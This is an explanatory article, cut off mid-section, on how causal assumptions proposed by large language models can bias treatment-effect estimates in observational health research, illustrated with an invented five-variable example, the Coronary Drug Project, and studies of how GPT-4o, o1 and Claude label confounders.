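# Causal Assumptions from Language Models in Health Research: Wrong Edges, Their Effects and Expert Review

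## Causal diagrams and what a language model adds to them

A causal diagram shows which variables in a study cause which others. Health researchers draw one when they estimate a treatment's effect from observational data, meaning records of ordinary care in which doctors and patients decided who took the treatment. They use the diagram to work out which patient characteristics the analysis has to hold constant. Since about 2022, some researchers have asked large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions in prose, to propose part or all of the diagram. Some proposals sound right but are wrong, and an analyst who relies on one may hold the wrong things constant and report an effect that does not exist.

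### Why the data are not enough

Researchers might use a prescription database to study whether a blood-pressure drug lowers the risk of stroke. Doctors give the drug to people with worse blood pressure, who have more strokes anyway, so a raw comparison can make a useful drug look harmful. A randomised trial avoids this problem because patients are assigned the drug at random, so the two groups start out alike. With a database, researchers have to compare patients who are already alike, and it is hard to decide in which respects they should be.

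*Causal inference* (Pearce and Lawlor, 2017) retells a textbook example in which the right analysis of the same numbers depends on what the groups represent. Patients who took a drug survived less often overall than those who did not, but among both men and women, those who took it survived more often. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can arise when the sex with the poorer outlook also takes the drug more often, and here the figures split by sex are the right ones. If the two groups were instead patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, with every number unchanged, the unsplit figures would be right, because the drug itself changes blood pressure and splitting patients by it removes part of the drug's effect.

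The same table therefore supports the conclusion that the drug helps under one label and that it harms under the other. Pearce and Lawlor stress that no statistical method can settle which case applies. Data from more patients would not settle it either. The analyst has to know from outside the data whether the third variable affects the treatment or the treatment affects it.

### Edges, paths and the backdoor criterion

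Researchers can record that outside knowledge in causal diagrams. *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (Greenland, Pearl and Robins, 1999) introduced these diagrams to epidemiologists. They are also called directed acyclic graphs, or DAGs, because every arrow has one direction and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started.

An edge is one arrow, such as drug → blood pressure, and it stands for a direct effect of the first variable on the second. Omitting an edge is a stronger assumption than drawing one. *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools* (Ellison and Rhoma, 2025) notes that a drawn edge leaves the size and sign of the effect open, while a missing edge fixes the effect at exactly zero.

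A path is any sequence of connected edges, whichever way the arrows point. It is open if it carries a statistical association between its two ends and closed if it does not. Three kinds of variable determine whether a path is open.

A confounder is a common cause of treatment and outcome. For example, the severity of a patient's hypertension before treatment affects both the prescription and the risk of stroke. The path drug ← severity → stroke is therefore open, and it mixes the effect of severity into the apparent effect of the drug. Adjusting for severity, for instance by comparing patients of equal severity, closes the path.

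A mediator is a variable on the causal path from treatment to outcome, such as blood pressure after treatment in drug → blood pressure → stroke. An analyst who wants the drug's total effect must not adjust for blood pressure, because doing so removes from the estimate the benefit that comes from lowering it.

A collider is a common effect of two other variables. Suppose the drug makes some patients faint, and both fainting and stroke put people in hospital. Admission is a collider between drug and stroke, and the path through it is closed unless researchers adjust for admission or study only inpatients. Inpatients who did not faint were admitted for some other reason, quite often a stroke. Strokes will therefore be less common among the drug takers, many of whom were admitted for fainting, and the drug will look protective even if it has no effect on stroke.

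Whether a variable is a mediator or a collider can depend on an assumption. Pearce and Lawlor treat post-treatment blood pressure in their example as a collider because they assume that recovery from the illness also changes it. If blood pressure instead affects recovery, it is a mediator. The direction of one arrow differs between the two diagrams, but the advice not to adjust for blood pressure is the same.

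The variables that an analysis holds constant form its adjustment set. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gave the standard test for a valid one, the backdoor criterion. A backdoor path is a path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment. A set passes the test if it contains no effect of the treatment and if it closes every backdoor path. When a set z passes, the risk of stroke if everybody took the drug follows from ordinary observed quantities:

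P(stroke if all take the drug) = Σ P(stroke | drug, z) × P(z), summed over all values of z

The analyst finds the stroke risk among drug takers at each level of severity and averages those risks, weighting each by the share of all patients at that level. The analyst then repeats the calculation for non-takers and compares the two averages.

Larger diagrams need more care. Pearce and Lawlor use one to examine whether obesity causes pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Socioeconomic position, smoking and the woman's age open four backdoor paths. Adjusting for age closes three of them, and adjusting for smoking closes the fourth. Smoking is also a collider between age and socioeconomic position, so adjusting for it opens a fifth path, but adjusting for age closes that one too. Adjusting for age and smoking is therefore enough, and researchers do not need to measure socioeconomic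 position. Pearce and Lawlor then add an unmeasured addictive personality that causes both smoking and obesity, and an edge from socioeconomic position to pre-eclampsia. With these additions, the diagram no longer shows whether adjusting for smoking removes more bias than it adds.

### Where the edges usually come from

Researchers choose the edges of a causal diagram using published studies, clinicians' knowledge and discussion, but they have little guidance on how to do so. Poppe, Steen and colleagues (2024), in *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, found eleven guides. One explained how to search the literature for this purpose, and none described how to consult experts.

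Drawing a causal diagram is slow mainly because the number of possible edges grows much faster than the number of variables. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 health articles published up to 2017 and found that the median diagram had 12 variables and 29 edges. Twelve variables make 66 pairs, so someone has to judge 132 possible arrows. *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)* (Ferguson, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure in which reviewers turn every study they find into a small diagram and examine each arrow in both directions. They ask whether the cause comes first, whether the effect is plausible and whether theory supports it. They then run a thought experiment about what would happen if the cause were different, and record their decisions.

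Drawing diagrams in a meeting is quicker but leaves gaps. In *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022), 20 patients, clinicians, researchers, health service commissioners and industry representatives met for two and a half hours to draw diagrams for online consultations in English primary care. They ran short of time, and the research team had to fill in missing arrows afterwards. Of the 15 confounders in the final diagram for one outcome, seven came from both the participants and the team's literature search, six from the team alone, and two (patients' level of English and their digital literacy) from the participants alone.

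Articles usually don't show the basis for their diagrams either. Of the 144 articles in Tennant and colleagues' review that made a diagram available, eight cited a source for at least one edge. None of the 234 articles reviewed reported checking a diagram against the data. The alternative to an LLM that drafts a diagram in minutes is therefore a laborious process whose published results are hard to verify.

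### What an analyst can ask for

An LLM-derived prior is a causal assumption that an analyst takes from a language model and uses before or alongside the patient data.

The simplest method is to ask the model about one edge at a time, such as whether a drug affects kidney function, then repeat the question for every pair of variables and assemble the answers. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, point to a flaw in this method that would remain even with a perfect expert. Smoking damages the lungs, and damaged lungs lead to respiratory disease. An expert asked only whether smoking causes respiratory disease would correctly answer yes, but an analyst who draws that answer as an edge adds a direct effect that does not exist. LLMs also make errors of their own, including loops, which a causal diagram cannot contain.

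A prompt that lists all the variables and asks for the whole graph at once includes the possible mediators. This task is also harder, according to *CausalBN-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of causal learning by LLMs, and the phrasing of the question affects the answer in both methods.

A third option is to ask the model for a list of confounders instead of a graph, such as the factors that influence both who gets a drug and who has a stroke. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) tried something close to this on four published health studies, looking for confounders that the original researchers had not measured. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini named reasonable candidates, but four studies is a small sample and "reasonable" is a modest standard. A list also has no arrows, so the analyst cannot tell from it whether a variable is a collider on some other path.

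Vashishtha and colleagues recommend asking the language model for a causal order, a ranking in which causes always come before their effects. In the lung example, smoking comes before respiratory disease whether or not the effect is direct, so the ambiguity disappears. An order is also enough for choosing an adjustment set. If the order is correct and the list includes every confounder, all the variables that come before the treatment form a valid set, though the condition about confounders is hard to meet in health data.

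Finally, the analyst can ask a language model to estimate how strongly each cause in a diagram affects its effect, as a coefficient. Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear-LLM-SCM*. They gave four models finished diagrams from seven real-world domains, not all of them medical, and ran every diagram 25 times per model at the setting meant to make answers repeatable. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B still gave different coefficients from run to run. The small Llama 3.1 8B varied less but was less accurate. Yamaoka and colleagues advise against using such estimates in real healthcare.

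Other studies use a language model's numbers more cautiously, as priors that the data then revise. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) did this for risk factors of disease. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) did it for adverse events in clinical trials. With priors from Llama 3.3 and 80% of the data, predictions were at least as good as those from a conventional meta-analytic approach with all the data. These priors enter the statistical model but don't determine which edges the causal diagram contains.

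### Two ways into the analysis

A proposed edge can affect the estimate by two routes. On the direct route, the analyst takes the adjustment set from the model's diagram and runs the analysis. Free software such as DAGitty applies the backdoor criterion to any diagram within moments, whether or not the diagram is correct. No step on this route checks the edge against the patient data, and the example of sex and blood pressure shows that one reversed arrow can reverse the conclusion.

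The other approach uses causal discovery, in which an algorithm infers a diagram from data. Such algorithms commonly test which variables remain associated when others are held constant, and discard the diagrams that do not fit. Usually several diagrams remain. *Causal diagrams in systems epidemiology* gives the standard example of three diagrams that imply the same statistical pattern but tell entirely different causal stories about the same three variables. The LLM's answer is then used to choose among the remaining diagrams, either as a constraint that the algorithm must satisfy or as a preference that enough data can outweigh. The data can therefore sometimes expose a wrong edge, but not when the remaining diagrams differ only in the direction of an arrow, which is often where the analyst wanted help.

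### The first tests and the "causal parrots" argument

In *Can Large Language Models Build Causal Graphs?*, Long, Schuster and Piché (2023) ran what they believed to be the first study of LLMs for drawing medical causal diagrams. They tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on four small diagrams of well-known relationships concerning alcohol, cancer, diabetes and obesity. For every ordered pair of variables, they gave GPT-3 two statements, one implying an arrow and one implying none, and counted the answer as correct if GPT-3 scored the true statement higher.

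Accuracy ranged from 0.33 to 1.00, and much of the range came from the wording. Opening the statement with "According to medical doctors" raised accuracy from 0.33 to 0.83 on the alcohol diagram and from 0.75 to 1.00 on the cancer diagram, but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.33 on the diabetes diagram. With four variables, a diagram has only twelve possible arrows, so one answer changes the score by about 0.08, but each of these changes involved more than two answers. Long and colleagues found the results encouraging because, for each diagram, some wording did better than guessing. However, an analyst with a new question has no answer key for identifying that wording. Long and colleagues concluded that researchers should use LLMs for this purpose only with expert verification.

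In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation for such uneven results. People can learn that altitude lowers temperature by measuring both on many mountains or by reading it in an encyclopedia. An LLM can learn it only by reading. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a model gets a causal question right only when the answer was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. On this view, the model repeats causal claims, true and false, without reasoning causally. They concede that they cannot prove this, because they would have to trace the relevant facts through the training data.

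The experiments by Zečević and colleagues only partly fit their conjecture. They asked GPT-3, GPT-4, Aleph Alpha's Luminous and Meta's OPT about every pair of variables in several known diagrams, using five wordings of the question. They then counted how many edges had to be added, deleted or reversed to turn each model's graph into the true one. On a standard cancer diagram, GPT-3 averaged 7.0 such edits and GPT-4 averaged 7.4. The true diagram has four edges, so a graph with no edges would have needed only four edits. This count favours models that propose few edges, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on a measure that also rewards correct edges. On 20 pure reasoning questions of the type "if A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got all of them right, although Zečević and colleagues suspect that the questions were in GPT-4's training data.

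All four models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The concern about sources is less dated. Clinicians also repeat what they have learned, such as that smoking causes cancer, but they may also know how doctors at the study hospital choose who gets the drug, which perhaps nobody has written down. Long and colleagues add that the text available to a model lags behind new diseases, and that much online writing uses the word "cause" loosely.

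## How one wrong edge changes a treatment-effect estimate

A wrong edge can do anything from leaving the estimate unchanged to reversing the conclusion, depending on where the edge lies in the diagram. An invented example shows this range better than real data can, because its true effect is known.

### An illustrative example with five variables

The numbers below are illustrative and come from no study. Patients with hypertension take different doses of a drug, T. Doctors prescribe higher doses to patients whose disease was more severe at the start, C. The drug lowers blood pressure, M. The outcome score, Y, is higher for patients in worse health, and K counts hospital admissions during follow-up. Each variable is a score measured from its average, and "noise" stands for all the other influences on it:

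- C has variance 1
- T = 0.5C + noise (variance 0.75)
- M = −0.6T + noise (variance 1)
- Y = −0.1T + 0.5M + 0.4C + noise (variance 0.75)
- K = −T + Y + noise (variance 1)

The drug improves the outcome by two routes. One unit of dose lowers the score directly by 0.1. It also lowers blood pressure by 0.6, and each unit of blood pressure is worth 0.5 on the score, which takes off another 0.3. The total effect is therefore −0.4. Putting the equation for M into the equation for Y gives the same answer in one line:

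Y = −0.4T + 0.4C + noise (variance 1)

An analyst with the true diagram adjusts for C alone. A linear regression of Y on T and C then gives −0.4, apart from chance variation. The table shows the estimates the analyst would get from four faulty diagrams.

| Error in the diagram | Analyst adjusts for | Estimated effect of T on Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | C | −0.4 |
| C → T is missing | nothing | −0.2 |
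| T → M is reversed | C and M | −0.1 |
| K appears as a cause of T and Y | C and K | +0.3 |
| An unrelated baseline variable appears as a cause of T and Y | C and that variable | −0.4 |

### Severity left out

If the edge C → T is missing, severity appears to affect only the outcome, so the analyst does not adjust for it. But patients on higher doses are sicker, with severity rising by 0.5 on average for each extra unit of dose. Each unit of severity adds 0.4 to the outcome score, so the comparison wrongly attributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the disease's effect to the drug. The estimate is −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, half the true benefit.

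An LLM could easily omit this edge, because reports of randomised trials describe patients whose treatment did not depend on severity, and a guideline may recommend one standard dose for everybody.

In real data, omitting a confounder can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) describes a 1986 comparison of treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery cleared 93.1% of small stones and 73.0% of large ones, while PCNL, a less invasive procedure, cleared 86.7% and 68.8%. Surgery did better in both groups, but PCNL had the higher overall success rate, 82.6% compared with 78.0%. This happened because doctors tended to choose PCNL for small stones, which are easier to clear. Small stones made up 77% of PCNL cases and 25% of surgery cases. Averaging the success rates over the stone sizes of all 700 patients, as the backdoor formula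 requires, gives about 83% for surgery and 78% for PCNL. An analyst whose diagram lacked the edge from stone size to treatment would see no need to adjust for stone size and would wrongly recommend PCNL.

### Blood pressure as a cause of treatment

Suppose the LLM reverses T → M. In the resulting diagram, blood pressure influences both the dose and the outcome, so an analyst who applies the backdoor criterion correctly will adjust for it as a confounder. A regression of Y on T, C and M then gives T a coefficient of −0.1, as in the original equation for Y. This estimate leaves out three quarters of the benefit, because the analyst is comparing patients with equal blood pressure and the drug works mostly by lowering blood pressure.

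This error is plausible because medical texts support both directions. Doctors prescribe the drug because blood pressure is high, and the drug then lowers it. Both statements are true, but the first is about a reading taken before the prescription and the second is about one taken months later. If the variable list has a single entry called "blood pressure", the LLM has to choose one direction, and the more familiar statement may be about the wrong reading.

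In Glymour's example, researchers make the same mistake if they adjust for cholesterol when studying whether exercise prevents heart attacks. The invented example is more favorable than most real studies because its estimate of −0.1 is still the drug's true direct effect. If an unrecorded factor such as diet affected both blood pressure and the outcome, blood pressure would also be a collider, and the adjusted estimate would match neither the drug's total effect nor its direct effect.

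### Hospital admissions as a baseline variable

The largest error in the table comes from hospital admissions (K). In the true diagram, K is a common effect of the drug and the outcome. Suppose the LLM mistakes K for a characteristic that patients had before treatment and draws K → T and K → Y. The analyst then adjusts for both K and C.

The result follows from a short calculation. Since K = −T + Y + noise, adding T to K gives Y plus noise of variance 1. A patient's dose and admissions therefore provide one imperfect reading of the outcome, K + T. The patient's dose and severity provide another, −0.4T + 0.4C, and its error also has variance 1. The two errors are independent and equally large, so the best prediction of Y is the average of the two readings:

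½(−0.4T + 0.4C) + ½(K + T) = 0.3T + 0.2C + 0.5K

The coefficient of T is now +0.3, so a drug that helps patients appears to harm them. In this example the drug reduces hospital admissions, so if a patient on a high dose has had as many admissions as a patient on a low dose, the high-dose patient is probably in worse health. The regression attributes this difference in health to the drug.

A larger study would make the false estimate more convincing but would not correct it. With 10,000 patients, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.32.

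An analyst can't infer the direction of the error just from knowing that K is a collider. If the drug directly raised admissions by one per unit of dose instead of lowering them by one, the same calculation would give −0.7, and the drug would look almost twice as effective as it is.

The mistake is easy to make because "hospital admissions" could mean admissions before or after treatment. Admissions in the year before treatment are a reasonable measure of how ill a patient already was. There is also a reasonable argument for adjusting for contact with the health system. Patients who frequently see doctors have more of their illnesses recorded, which can make unrelated conditions appear linked. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes a simulation study in which adjusting for the number of encounters removed this bias, but according to the same post, the number of encounters is probably a collider.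 Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) warn in *Healthcare Utilization is a Collider* that collider bias is a common threat to clinical research and that teaching and literature in health informatics rarely mention it.

The choice of patients can bias an estimate in the same way. Glymour describes early COVID-19 studies that relied on available test results. Hospitals tested people with severe illness, while healthcare workers took frequent tests because of their jobs. Among those tested, healthcare workers were therefore less likely than others to have severe disease, so their occupation seemed to protect them.

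### Critical and harmless errors

A critical error is a wrong or missing edge that leads the analyst to choose an invalid adjustment set for the effect under study. Any other error is harmless for that effect, even if it is a serious medical mistake.

The last row of the table shows a harmless error. An LLM might claim that blood group affects both dose and outcome, perhaps because some article links blood group to heart disease. If blood group is unrelated to either, adjusting for it leaves the estimate at −0.4. Omitting the drug's direct effect, T → Y, would also be harmless, because the analyst would still adjust for C and nothing else. A false edge from severity to blood pressure would be harmless too.

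The number of wrong edges is therefore a poor guide to how much they distort the estimate. The blood-group error and the admissions error each take two edits to repair, so they count equally on the measure that Zečević and colleagues used, but the blood-group error leaves the estimate unchanged while the admissions error reverses its sign.

Wrong edges can have a different effect together than alone. If the LLM reverses only Y → K, admissions look like a mediator, the analyst leaves them out, and the estimate stays correct. If it reverses only T → K, the diagram contains a loop from drug to outcome to admissions and back to the drug, which any DAG software will reject. Reversing both edges removes the loop and produces the +0.3. Two other errors in the table, leaving out severity and adjusting for blood pressure, together give +0.1, although neither alone changes the sign.

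Whether an error is critical also depends on which effect is being estimated. The missing edge C → T halves the estimated effect of the drug. But a researcher who used the same faulty diagram to estimate the effect of blood pressure on the outcome would adjust for dose. This adjustment also closes every backdoor path in the true diagram, so the researcher would get the correct answer of 0.5. Reviewers therefore cannot grade an edge as critical until they know which effect the study will estimate.

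*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) similarly sorts adjustment variables into good controls, which reduce bias, bad controls, which increase it, and neutral controls, which do neither. Its examples contradict two common rules of thumb, that adjusting for anything that precedes treatment is safe and that adjusting for anything that follows it is not. A variable that precedes treatment can be a collider between two unmeasured causes, one affecting the treatment and the other the outcome, so adjusting for it can add bias. Some variables that follow treatment lie on no relevant path, and adjusting for them does no harm. A correct causal order would have prevented all three critical errors in the table, and it is enough for choosing an adjustment set when the list includes every confounder.

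Neutral controls still affect precision. Cinelli and colleagues note that adjusting for a variable that affects only the outcome tends to narrow the confidence interval, while adjusting for one that affects only the treatment can widen it. When a confounder is missing from the data, adjusting for a variable that affects only the treatment can also increase the bias from that confounder.

### Bias amplification

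In the example, severity explains a quarter of the variation in dose. Suppose that doctors' prescribing habits explain another half of that variation, and that they affect the outcome only through the dose. An LLM would be right to list these habits as an influence on the dose. But if it also draws a false edge from them to the outcome, the graph will show them as a confounder.

If the analysis already adjusts for severity, also adjusting for prescribing habits leaves the estimate at −0.4. The standard error, which measures chance variation in the estimate, grows by about 70% because less variation in dose is left for estimating the effect. If nobody recorded severity, adjusting for prescribing habits moves the estimate from −0.2 to 0.0, so the drug appears to have no effect.

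This is bias amplification. Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, gives a formula for linear models like this one:

bias after adjustment = bias before adjustment ÷ (1 − share of treatment variance that the added variable explains)

The bias before adjustment is 0.2, and prescribing habits explain half of the variation in dose, so adjustment doubles the bias to 0.4 and cancels the true effect of −0.4. If prescribing habits explained 60% of the variation, the bias would be 0.5 and the estimate would be +0.1.

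Patients differ in dose partly because their doctors have different prescribing habits, and that part of the variation is unrelated to how ill they are. Comparing only patients whose doctors have the same habits removes this variation. Severity then accounts for half of the remaining differences in dose instead of a quarter, so the comparison is more confounded.

An analyst is unlikely to notice the problem in the data. Prescribing habits come before treatment, are associated with both treatment and outcome, and remain associated with the outcome among patients on the same dose. Pearl observes that an ordinary confounder has all of these properties too.

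Adjusting for even a genuine confounder can amplify bias if its effect on the outcome is small compared with its effect on treatment. If prescribing habits also worsened the outcome directly, adjusting for them would reduce the total bias only when that effect exceeded about 0.28 on the scale of the example. Pearl therefore objects to the common advice to adjust for everything that predicts treatment and prefers to rank variables by their importance for the outcome. But he notes that in nonlinear models, adjusting for a variable that affects the outcome only through treatment can sometimes reduce bias, or create bias where there was none.

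Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Myers and colleagues suggested that, for a variable of this kind, the reduction in bias usually outweighs the amplification. *Invited Commentary* (2011), published in the same issue of the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, replied that amplification may build up faster than bias reduction when analysts adjust for many variables. An analyst who accepts a long list of candidate confounders from an LLM would be adjusting for many variables.

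### The Coronary Drug Project

We can seldom tell how far a real study's estimate is from the truth, because the true effect is unknown. The placebo arm of the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial in men who had survived a heart attack, is an exception. The trial gave 2,789 men a placebo. Among those who took less than 80% of their capsules, 28% died within five years, compared with 15% of those who took more. Since a placebo should not prevent death, the true effect of taking it is close to zero and nearly all of the gap must be bias.

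In 1980 the trial's investigators reported a gap of 13.1 percentage points. Adjusting for 40 characteristics measured at the start of the trial reduced it only to 9.4. Many trialists concluded that no adjustment could make patients who take their pills comparable with patients who do not. Murray and Hernán reanalysed the data in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2016) and reduced the gap to 2.5 points. They improved the analysis further in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018). The table gives each gap in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the last column.

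| Analysis | Unadjusted | Adjusted for baseline variables | Also adjusted for follow-up variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 13.1 | 9.4 | no method available |
| 2016 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 (−2.1 to 7.0) |
| 2018, main model | 9.6 | 1.5 | 0.01 (−12.2 to 13.2) |

Better covariates explain only part of the fall, because the statistical methods also improved. The 1980 team counted a man as taking no capsules whenever he missed a visit. Men who had missed their previous visit died at 1.8 times the rate of men who had attended, so this rule moved dying men into the group with poor adherence. Murray and Hernán instead carried forward each man's last known adherence, excluded him from the analysis after more than three missed visits in a row, and used a regression model suited to a yes-or-no outcome. With baseline variables alone, these changes reduced the gap from 9.4 to 7.0.

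The remaining drop, from 7.0 to 2.5, came from adjusting for variables recorded during follow-up, such as heart failure, angina and smoking, which affected whether men kept taking their capsules. The 1980 team had collected much of this information but had no valid method for using it. Murray and Hernán used inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose adherence was unusual for their medical history, so that adherence is no longer associated with the recorded history. The division between the two steps is approximate, because some of the original data had become corrupted and Murray and Hernán's repeat of the 1980 analysis gave 10.9 instead of 9.4.

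The 2018 analysis accounted for when each man died and compared men who always took at least 80% of their capsules with men who never did. Alternative versions of the model gave gaps between −0.7 and 4.5 points. The estimate of 0.01 leaves almost no gap, but its confidence interval is wide enough to include the 1980 gap of 9.4 points. The 2016 estimate is better evidence that the adjustment worked because its confidence interval is narrower.

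The 2018 analysis includes blood pressure as both a baseline variable and a follow-up variable, so a diagram with one entry for blood pressure could not represent the analysis. Such a diagram would also be inadequate for a trial arm with an active drug, where earlier doses might affect each reading, which might in turn affect later doses.

Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation*, used the same placebo arm to compare several ways of drawing a diagram. When they adjusted only for baseline values, every diagram gave much the same biased estimate, so many disagreements about edges mattered little in these data compared with the error of ignoring what happened during follow-up. When they added follow-up values, the diagram that started from causes of death performed best. Their results also agreed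 with the theory that adjusting for variables that predict only the treatment may leave more bias, and they recommend starting a diagram with everything that affects the outcome. *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024) later used the trial's variables to test whether LLMs can recognise confounders.

### Evidence of harm from LLM-proposed edges

People made all of these real mistakes without a language model. A brief search of PubMed and recent preprints found no published clinical study shown to have reached a wrong result because of an LLM-proposed edge. The case for harm is therefore indirect and rests on the arithmetic of adjustment, real estimates distorted by the same kind of human error, and tests of how often LLMs make such errors.

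The lack of a documented case is weak evidence of safety, since researchers rarely check even diagrams drawn by people for this kind of damage. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 diagrams from four leading journals. In 23 cases, the researchers had adjusted for variables that their own diagram did not call for, and in 16 of those, most of the extra variables were not confounders according to the diagram. Only three of the 72 diagrams showed a collider. Deng and Du did not examine how the mismatches affected the published estimates. Direct evidence on collider bias is also scarce. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias*, a study of obesity, diabetes and shoulder injuries, notes that most published examples are hypothetical or simulated.

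To show that an LLM's edge causes harm, researchers would need to run the analysis with and without the edge in a study where the true effect is known, as in the placebo arm. The invented example shows that the difference could be large, but its coefficients were chosen to make the errors visible. In a real study, the same wrong edge might move the estimate by less than its margin of error.

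## How well models choose what to adjust for

The most direct way to test a language model's choice of adjustment variables is to compare it with an expert list. In late 2024, Huntington-Klein and Murray did this for the placebo arm of the Coronary Drug Project with three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked the models which variables confound the link between taking the capsules and dying.

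### The Coronary Drug Project test

Huntington-Klein and Murray assembled 172 candidate variables, counting measurements taken both at the start of the trial and during follow-up as two variables each. Some came from three analyses of confounding in this trial, published in 1980, 2016 and 2024. Others, such as hair loss and short-sightedness, were in the trial's records but not selected in any of those analyses.

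The models answered two kinds of prompt. The direct prompt asked whether a variable was a confounder, with "not sure" as a third option. The indirect prompt asked separately whether the variable affected a patient's decision to take the drug and whether it affected mortality. The main versions of the prompts included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o and Claude answered each prompt ten times, and o1-preview answered each once. The table shows the share of all 172 variables that each model labelled as confounders.

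| Model | Direct prompt | Indirect prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.9% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.7% | 93.6% |

Experts had rejected at least 79 of the 172 variables, so a model that agreed with them completely would have labelled at most 54% as confounders. All three models exceeded that share on both prompts.

Part of the excess on the indirect prompt comes from the scoring rule. Huntington-Klein and Murray counted a variable as a confounder if the model reported a causal effect or a statistical link in both answers, whereas a true confounder is a common cause. By this standard, o1-preview linked all 172 variables to mortality, including short-sightedness.

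The overall rates would matter less if the models had mostly selected the right variables to adjust for. The next table splits the results by group.

| Variables | Examples | Direct prompt, three models | Indirect prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for in 1980 | age, smoking | high for all three | 80–86% |
| Added in 2016 | angina during follow-up | at least half for GPT-4o, under half for the others | 80–86% |
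| Added by experts in 2024 | depression, education | 53–63% | 80–86% |
| Removed by experts in 2024 | heart rate, white blood cell count | higher than for the added variables | 65–74% |
| Never selected | hair loss, blood type | higher than for the 2016 additions, except for GPT-4o | 65–74% |

Claude's overall rate of 89.5% is higher than any of its group figures, so the group figures probably count only variables that got the label in all ten runs.

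On the direct prompt, the models did well with the 1980 list and badly with the later changes to it. The 2016 additions are follow-up readings of illnesses and medicines for which the 1980 list had only the starting values. Adjusting for follow-up readings removed most of the remaining gap in deaths, but Claude and o1-preview missed more than half of the additions. Avoiding variables that come after treatment can't fully explain this, because both models accepted the removed variables, which are also follow-up readings, more often than the additions.

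On the indirect prompt, Claude and o1-preview answered yes for rejected variables nearly as often as for accepted ones. GPT-4o answered yes less often, but did so most often for the variables that experts had removed.

The direct prompt, which asked for an immediate answer without reasoning, didn't help. With it, Claude accepted every variable on the 1980 list, every removed variable and nearly all of the never-selected ones, while GPT-4o accepted no more than half of any group.

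### What a yes is worth

A model can find most of the true confounders by labeling almost every variable as a confounder. Measuring both sensitivity and specificity, as is done for diagnostic tests, reveals this problem. Sensitivity is the share of true confounders that the model labels as confounders. Specificity is the share of other variables that it correctly labels as not confounders.

Sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% when a model's answers carry no information. For example, a model that answers yes for every variable has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, and one that answers yes at random three times in four has 75% and 25%. Using the midpoints of the ranges in the table, Claude on the indirect prompt had a sensitivity of about 83% and a specificity of about 30%, which add up to 113%.

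Suppose an analyst has 100 candidate variables and half of them are real confounders. Claude would accept about 42 of the 50 real confounders and 35 of the other 50 variables. Of the 77 accepted variables, 54% would be real confounders, compared with 50% of the original candidates. If only 20 of the 100 candidates were real confounders, Claude would accept about 73 variables, and 23% of those would be real.

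Adjusting for many of the false candidates, such as blood type, would do no harm. But the candidates also included cause of death and the return of unused study medication. Returned medication is almost a record of the treatment itself, so adjusting for it would mean comparing men who took about the same number of capsules, which would remove most of the variation the study needs.

### Repeated runs and reordered options

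Huntington-Klein and Murray set GPT-4o and Claude to allow some random variation in their answers. On the direct prompt, Claude gave the same label in all ten runs for 65% of variables, and GPT-4o for 63%. On the indirect prompt, Claude's figure rose to 76% and GPT-4o's fell to 40%. For 23% of variables, GPT-4o split its ten answers five to five or six to four, which an analyst who asked only once would not see.

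They also moved the "not sure" option from last place to first. They sorted variables by whether a model labelled them confounders always, sometimes or never. After this change, 37% of variables switched category with Claude and 66% with GPT-4o.

Ten new runs would move some variables between categories even with the order unchanged, so those two figures overstate the effect of changing the order. Chance would practically never produce a complete reversal, from never to always or from always to never, but about 8 of the 172 variables reversed completely with Claude and about 28 with GPT-4o.

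### Fifteen diagrams for a statin study

In *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, Aziz and Brookhart (2025) asked models for whole diagrams instead of single labels. The diagrams were for a hypothetical study of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent cardiovascular disease in adults. They gave GPT-4o four kinds of prompt: a bare request, one with a worked example, one with step-by-step instructions, and one that asked the model to reason in stages. They also gave the bare request to o1, a model that OpenAI built for multi-step reasoning. They ran each combination three times, producing 15 diagrams. The two researchers judged each diagram separately and disagreed once when they compared their judgments.

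Fourteen of the 15 diagrams were free of loops, though a diagram without loops can still be badly wrong. The other diagram had a two-way arrow between statin use and cholesterol. Aziz and Brookhart suggest that the arrow may stand for a relationship over time, in which case the diagram needed separate entries for earlier and later cholesterol.

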